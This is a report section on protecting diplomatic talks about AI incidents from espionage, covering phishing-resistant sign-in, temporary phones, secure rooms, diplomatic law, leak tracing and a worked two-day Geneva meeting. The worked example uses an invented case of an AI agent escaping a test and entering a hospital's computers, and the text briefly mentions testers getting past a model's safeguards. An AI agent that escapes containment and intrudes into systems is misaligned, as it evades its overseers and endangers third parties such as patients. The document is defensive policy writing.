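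A physical security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop, protects the sign-in. The website sends a random challenge, and the key signs it with a secret number. Each secret number works for only one web address, so a fake page gets no usable signature. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed the known attacks on this system and built two themselves. They found that an attacker had to control the victim's device or be physically close to defeat the key itself, and concluded that the claim of resistance to phishing "largely holds true".

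Attackers can get around a security key much more easily than they can defeat it. They can use a fake sign-in page to tell a delegate that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password, which succeeds if the account still accepts one. CISA therefore advises people to switch off weaker sign-in methods, including codes sent by text message, once they have a key. A delegate who does this may be locked out if the key is lost abroad, so it is sensible to carry two in separate bags.

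Security keys don't stop device-code phishing, and the 15-minute limit on the codes no longer helps much. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* describes attackers who got around the limit by generating codes automatically. Microsoft calls device-code sign-in high-risk and recommends blocking it wherever possible.

Blocking device codes causes problems for some Teams meeting-room equipment, which needs them during setup and when its password changes. An administrator can exempt the room's account but, according to Microsoft, cannot limit the exemption to that purpose. Whoever controls the account can then use device codes for anything else the policy covers, so the list of exemptions should be short and monitored.

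An employer can't set rules for a professor's private mailbox. Google's Advanced Protection Program, which anyone can join, partly fills this gap. According to Roncone and Shields, it prevents an account from creating app passwords, which would have stopped the attack on Keir Giles.

Phishing training is popular but has little effect. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Training people when they fell for a test email made them only 2 per cent less likely to click, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. Three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training material.

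The choice of bait made a much bigger difference. Only 1.82 per cent of recipients followed a link about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent followed one about holiday rules. An invitation to discuss the recipient's own subject probably works more like the message about holiday rules. The study covered hospital staff rather than diplomats and did not test the weeks of polite correspondence that deceived Giles, but it gives no reason to expect that training would have protected him.

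Having staff report suspicious emails works better than the usual phishing training. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that the training could make people more susceptible, but that employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new campaigns quickly.

A meeting's participants have many employers, so the organisers need to set up one reporting desk for all of them. If an attacker emails ten participants and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, a shared desk has about an 89 per cent chance of receiving at least one report. If participants report to their own employers instead, an employer with only one of the ten on its staff has a 20 per cent chance.

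### Phones and laptops

The American delegation to Beijing in May 2026 used only temporary phones and clean laptops, according to the South Korean outlet fnnews (2026). Staff left their personal devices on the presidential aircraft in Faraday bags, which block radio signals, and had orders not to use hotel Wi-Fi or shared USB charging points. Before the flight home, American officials collected the badges and pins that the Chinese hosts had given to staff and reporters. These and the temporary phones went into a bin at the foot of the aircraft steps, according to AFP's *Showdowns and spycraft on Trump-Xi summit sidelines* (2026).

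The procedure was different after the Shenzhen meeting in November. A crew member collected the staff's spare phones on board to be destroyed or erased, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*. Reporters had to keep any phone they had used in China in a signal-blocking bag until they landed. Those who had left their normal phones on the plane could use them at once, but those who had not brought a spare had no phone for the flight. Katz (2026) notes in *Reporters' Phones Confiscated Aboard Air Force One After Trump Leaves China* that the order raised questions about press access.

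The November procedure looks better, because the hosts may have been able to recover data from the phones in the Beijing bin unless somebody wiped them first. But destroying phones also destroys any evidence of an attack. The infections in Armenia came to light only because people let analysts examine their phones, so a delegation should keep a few phones for inspection. The US government has not published findings from any of these devices, and there is no public evidence that the devices prevented a theft.

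A temporary phone should limit what a thief can get, because it has no old messages, no family photographs and few contacts. It does not protect new conversations, and a delegate who signs in to their normal mailbox on it loses most of the benefit.

The evidence is better for Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that turns off or restricts features attackers might exploit. Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful attack with commercial spyware on a device in this mode. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* adds that the head of Amnesty International's security lab had not seen one either. Spyware that defeats Lockdown Mode may also be hard to detect, so successful attacks could have gone unnoticed. But the mode's only drawback is some inconvenience with attachments and websites, so every delegate with an iPhone should turn it on.

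A delegation can follow both American and British advice on messaging apps by using an end-to-end encrypted app for logistics, such as arranging dinner, and keeping its negotiating position off messaging apps. CISA, responding to Chinese hackers who had broken into phone companies, tells highly targeted people to use only end-to-end encrypted communications and names Signal as an example. The British cyber agency NCSC (2026), responding to Russian hackers who take over accounts, tells people at high risk not to share sensitive information through messaging apps at all.

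Both governments also recommend regularly checking linked devices, which CISA emphasized more in its November 2025 update, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Warns of Rising Global Campaigns Targeting Secure Messaging Apps*. The NCSC and the American agencies suggest using disappearing messages, but warn officials to check record-keeping rules first.

### Rooms, connections and paper

| Measure | What it protects against | What it costs | What it leaves open |
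|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, laptops and smartwatches in lockers outside the room | Spyware that records through a delegate's own device | Delegates must leave the room to look something up or call home | A recorder that somebody hides on purpose |
| A search for listening devices, then a guard on the door | Microphones planted earlier | Specialists, several hours and the owner's permission | Devices that the search misses or that arrive afterwards |
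| The delegation's own mobile hotspot, or a travel router with an encrypted link to the employer | Tampered hotel or conference Wi-Fi | Equipment, and a technician to run it | What the host's phone companies can see |
| Numbered paper drafts, counted at every break | Theft of a draft from a mailbox | Slow editing and a lot of printing | Copying by hand, and memory |
| No AI note-takers or translation apps | Recordings on an outside company's servers | Human interpreters and note-takers | Secret use, or dictation in the hotel afterwards |

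Microsoft, the source of the advice on connections, also recommends that organisers ask whether an event needs the venue's Wi-Fi at all. A two-day meeting of 20 people can usually manage without it, but a summit with thousands of delegates and journalists probably can't. Microsoft also suggests giving hotels as little information as possible about who guests are and whom they work for.

Searches for hidden microphones can fail, and no published study appears to show how often they succeed. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden Great Seal of the United States, which the embassy hung in his study. The microphone inside had no battery or wires, and worked only when Soviet technicians aimed a radio beam at it from outside. The Americans did not find it until 1952. Modern equipment can detect electronic parts that are switched off, but searchers still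 have to examine the right object, and the building's owner may not want holes in the walls.

Numbered paper copies have a mixed record too. During the talks on a trade agreement between the EU and the United States, officials kept the joint drafts in guarded reading rooms, where members of parliament had to hand in their phones and could only take notes. In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the drafts anyway. Paper copies protect against remote hacking, but a reader who thinks the public should see the text can still leak it.

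### Choosing a host and a venue

Meeting in a neutral country means that neither side has the host's powers over police and telephone companies. It does not keep out spies from other countries, as the infected hotel computers in Geneva showed, and the host may have its own interest in the talks.

An embassy or permanent mission keeps out the host country's police and hotel staff, but makes it easy for its owner to eavesdrop. In Geneva in the 1980s, American and Soviet arms negotiators met alternately at each other's missions. Each side had to assume that the other could hear everything said in the other's mission, but both faced the same risk, and neither needed to discuss its private position while visiting. Alternating between missions is probably the best model for US–China talks on AI incidents.

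International organisations offer experienced staff, interpreters and a building that no delegation owns. But many people pass through the building, and delegations keep offices there for years. In early 2003, staff at the Council of the European Union in Brussels found eavesdropping equipment on the telephone lines of several delegations, including those of France and Germany. Somebody had probably installed it while the building was under construction in the 1990s. The Belgian authorities never brought anyone to trial.

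Online meetings cost little and avoid the risks of hotels and airports, but their security depends on every participant's device and connection. In March 2024, Russian state media published a recording of German air force officers discussing the possible delivery of Taurus missiles to Ukraine. Germany's defence minister said that one participant had joined over an insecure connection from a hotel in Singapore. Online meetings suit drafting, scheduling and exchanges about published methods, but a government should not use one to discuss a flaw that has not been fixed.

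### What the law protects

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 forbids the host state's officials to enter a foreign embassy without the consent of its head. The embassy's archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are, so the host may not search or seize them, and official correspondence has the same protection. The host may not open the diplomatic bag, the sealed consignment in which an embassy sends its papers. An embassy needs the host's consent to install a radio transmitter, which may affect a delegation that wants its own satellite link.

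The convention covers embassies and their accredited staff, but it doesn't automatically cover an engineer who flies in from a ministry for two days. A separate 1969 convention protects such temporary missions, but neither the United States nor China has joined it, so their visitors rely on custom, local law or an exchange of letters before the trip.

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects participants in meetings that the UN convenes. Government representatives may not be arrested or have their personal baggage seized while they carry out their duties or travel to and from the meeting. Their papers are inviolable, and they may use codes and couriers. Experts working for the UN have similar protection. The convention does not cover a summit that a government organises itself, as Britain did at Bletchley Park, but the host can extend the same rights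 by agreement. Members of a track II dialogue generally have no more protection than other visitors.

These rules work fairly well against open interference, because a customs officer who wants to copy a diplomat's laptop has to break a treaty in front of a witness. The rules rarely deter secret spying, because the victim has to discover it and then prove who did it, which usually means revealing its own sources. The victim normally responds by expelling a few diplomats, and the other government then expels the same number. The United States and China also can't easily take each other to court under the 1961 convention, because the United States withdrew in 2018 from the protocol that allows such cases and China never joined it.

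Governments have also spied on the UN without legal consequences. In January 2003 an American intelligence official asked GCHQ to help eavesdrop on members of the Security Council before an expected vote on war with Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the request. British prosecutors charged her and later dropped the case, and nobody stood trial for the spying. The alleged bugging in Timor-Leste never led to a ruling either.

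### Planning for failure

Some of these measures will fail, so each delegation should decide in advance which facts to keep out of the room entirely. Its members can ask what damage each fact would do if a newspaper printed it the next morning, and whether that damage could be repaired. The agenda of a technical meeting would cause no trouble, but the delegation should keep out unrepaired flaws, the names of companies that reported incidents in confidence, and descriptions of how a government detected the other side's hackers.

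Separating political from technical sessions limits the damage further. Engineers who don't know their government's reservation point can't reveal it, and infecting their laptops won't help a spy find it. Likewise, political negotiators don't need to know how testers got past a model's safeguards. However, engineers may agree to something politically important that looks like a detail. The delegation's leader should therefore review the results each evening, in a place the delegation trusts, before anyone treats them as settled.

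An organiser can trace leaks by giving each delegation a slightly different draft. Two harmless wordings at each of six places in the text give 64 possible versions, enough for 40 delegations. If a newspaper prints the whole text, the organiser can tell whose copy it had. If it prints only a passage with three of the six places, there are eight possible combinations, so about five delegations remain under suspicion.

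Marking each copy of a draft to trace leaks has serious limits. Greenpeace said it had retyped the trade documents because someone seemed to have marked them so that each copy could be identified. Retyping removes altered spacing or hidden dots but not altered wording, though a leaker who compares two copies will notice the changed words too. A mark can also only identify which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If a foreign service hacked a delegation's mailbox and leaked its draft, the delegation would look exactly as if it had leaked the draft on purpose, and accusing it would help the hackers.

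Delegations that argue for hours over "shall" and "should" also need to know that they all have the same text. If a host secretly marks copies by varying the wording, delegations will lose confidence in the host when they find out. Marking is easier to defend within one delegation whose members know it may happen, and openly numbered copies are better for sharing text between delegations.

False information carries a greater risk. A government that suspects somebody is reading its mail can send itself an invented proposal and see whether the other side reacts. A lack of reaction does not prove the mailbox is safe, because the reader may be waiting. If the other side reacts and later discovers the trick, it will have reason to doubt genuine messages. That would be especially harmful in talks about an incident channel, which is useful only if each government believes the other's alerts.

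The two sides should also agree beforehand how to report a breach. Allies that exchange classified information usually require each other to report a loss. EU law requires essential companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious cyber incident and a fuller notice within 72, a timetable that negotiators could borrow. Rival governments would have to require less detail from each other. A notice could state which shared papers somebody may have seen, since when, and whether access has ended. The sender should not have to explain how it found out or whom it blames, because a government would probably not report the breach on those terms. In return, the recipient could promise not to publicise the notice.

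After an account breach, a delegate has to change the password and also look for unfamiliar passkeys, app passwords and linked devices. Berladskyy and Aßmuth point out that an attacker who has added their own passkey can still get in after a password change. According to FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), a stolen Signal backup recovery key, which unlocks a user's stored messages, still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim has to generate a new key, but the thief keeps any messages already downloaded.

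### A two-day meeting on AI incidents

Suppose states A and B want to agree on what an alert about an AI incident should contain. Each sends seven people to Geneva: a leader, three engineers, a lawyer, an interpreter and a security officer. They will meet at A's mission on the first day and B's on the second.

| When | What the two sides do |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before | Each government writes its own list of facts that may not enter the room. The two agree to work only with invented incidents. |
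| Five weeks before | A's embassy delivers the invitation to B's foreign ministry on paper. The security officers exchange phone numbers in person and agree that neither side will ever send a sign-in link or a code. They also agree on the form of a breach notice. |
| Three weeks before | The missions book the hotel rooms without mentioning the meeting. There is no event app and no public list of participants. |
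| One week before | Travellers receive temporary phones and laptops with new accounts, two security keys each, and only the papers they need. Administrators block device-code sign-in for these accounts. |
| First day, at A's mission | Everyone leaves their devices in lockers. The leaders open the meeting, then the engineers work through an invented case in which an AI agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers in a third country. They write on 14 numbered copies, which the security officers count at every break. |
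| First evening | Each delegation reports home from its own mission, never from the hotel. |
| Second day, at B's mission | The engineers practise sending and confirming an alert. The leaders agree on a two-page summary, the only text that both sides will keep. |
| Second afternoon | The two security officers shred the numbered copies together. Handwritten notes go home in the diplomatic bags. |
| The following week | Each side closes the temporary accounts and examines a few of the phones. Officials write their reports and destroy the notes, except those that the law requires them to keep. |

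On the first evening, one of B's engineers gets an email with a "revised agenda" and a code to enter. The engineer reports it to B's security officer, who calls A's security officer on the number they exchanged five weeks earlier. A has sent nothing, and both leaders warn their teams before breakfast. Neither side can tell who sent the email, but the sender knows about the meeting and at least one email address.

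At lunch on the second day, only 13 of the 14 copies come back. A's lawyer can't find the other one. As agreed, A's leader notifies B that copy 9, which has eleven pages, has been missing since mid-morning. The draft contains nothing from either government's list, so the talks continue. Both governments now assume that outsiders may know the proposed alert categories, and they drop one example that would have helped an attacker stay below the threshold.

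This plan would not protect the meeting from a participant who works for a foreign service, and each side must assume that the other listened in when it hosted. But an outsider who defeated several of the measures would get only a draft about invented incidents and access to some new email accounts.

### Who gets left out

These protections are much easier for a large foreign ministry to provide than for a small one. A cheap phone, a basic laptop and two security keys cost very roughly 900 dollars per traveller, which a campaign group or a poor country's delegation may not have. Few such groups or delegations employ anyone who can search a room for hidden devices. Closed meetings also exclude outsiders who notice mistakes, as METR did in Anthropic's risk report. A host can also use security as a pretext to refuse a critic accreditation without giving evidence.

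The objection is strong for meetings that write general rules, because the rules affect everyone, the drafts usually leak, and excluded governments have good reason to resent the result, as they did in Copenhagen. Such meetings need protected accounts and a reporting desk more than sealed rooms. The objection is weaker for a session on an unrepaired flaw, where each extra participant adds risk and most could do nothing with the details. Organisers can use the tiers that Thurnherr proposed for evaluation results, closing the sessions that need it and publishing a general summary of the discussion.

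Small organisations that are excluded from a meeting are still vulnerable to spies and useful to them. Independent experts will go on commenting on drafts by email whether or not they attend. CISA's spyware alert of November 2025 points small organisations to separate guidance for groups with limited resources, according to the National Law Review.

Giving poorer delegations money is better than lending them equipment. Delegations that borrow phones from the host have to trust devices it has prepared, and British intelligence used free internet cafés to spy on delegates at a summit Britain hosted in 2009. A travel fund run by the UN or a foundation could let each delegation buy its own phones and security keys. Several small delegations could choose and share a technician. Scientists without a security clearance could review the method for an incident alert using invented cases, as in the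 Geneva example, without needing any secrets.
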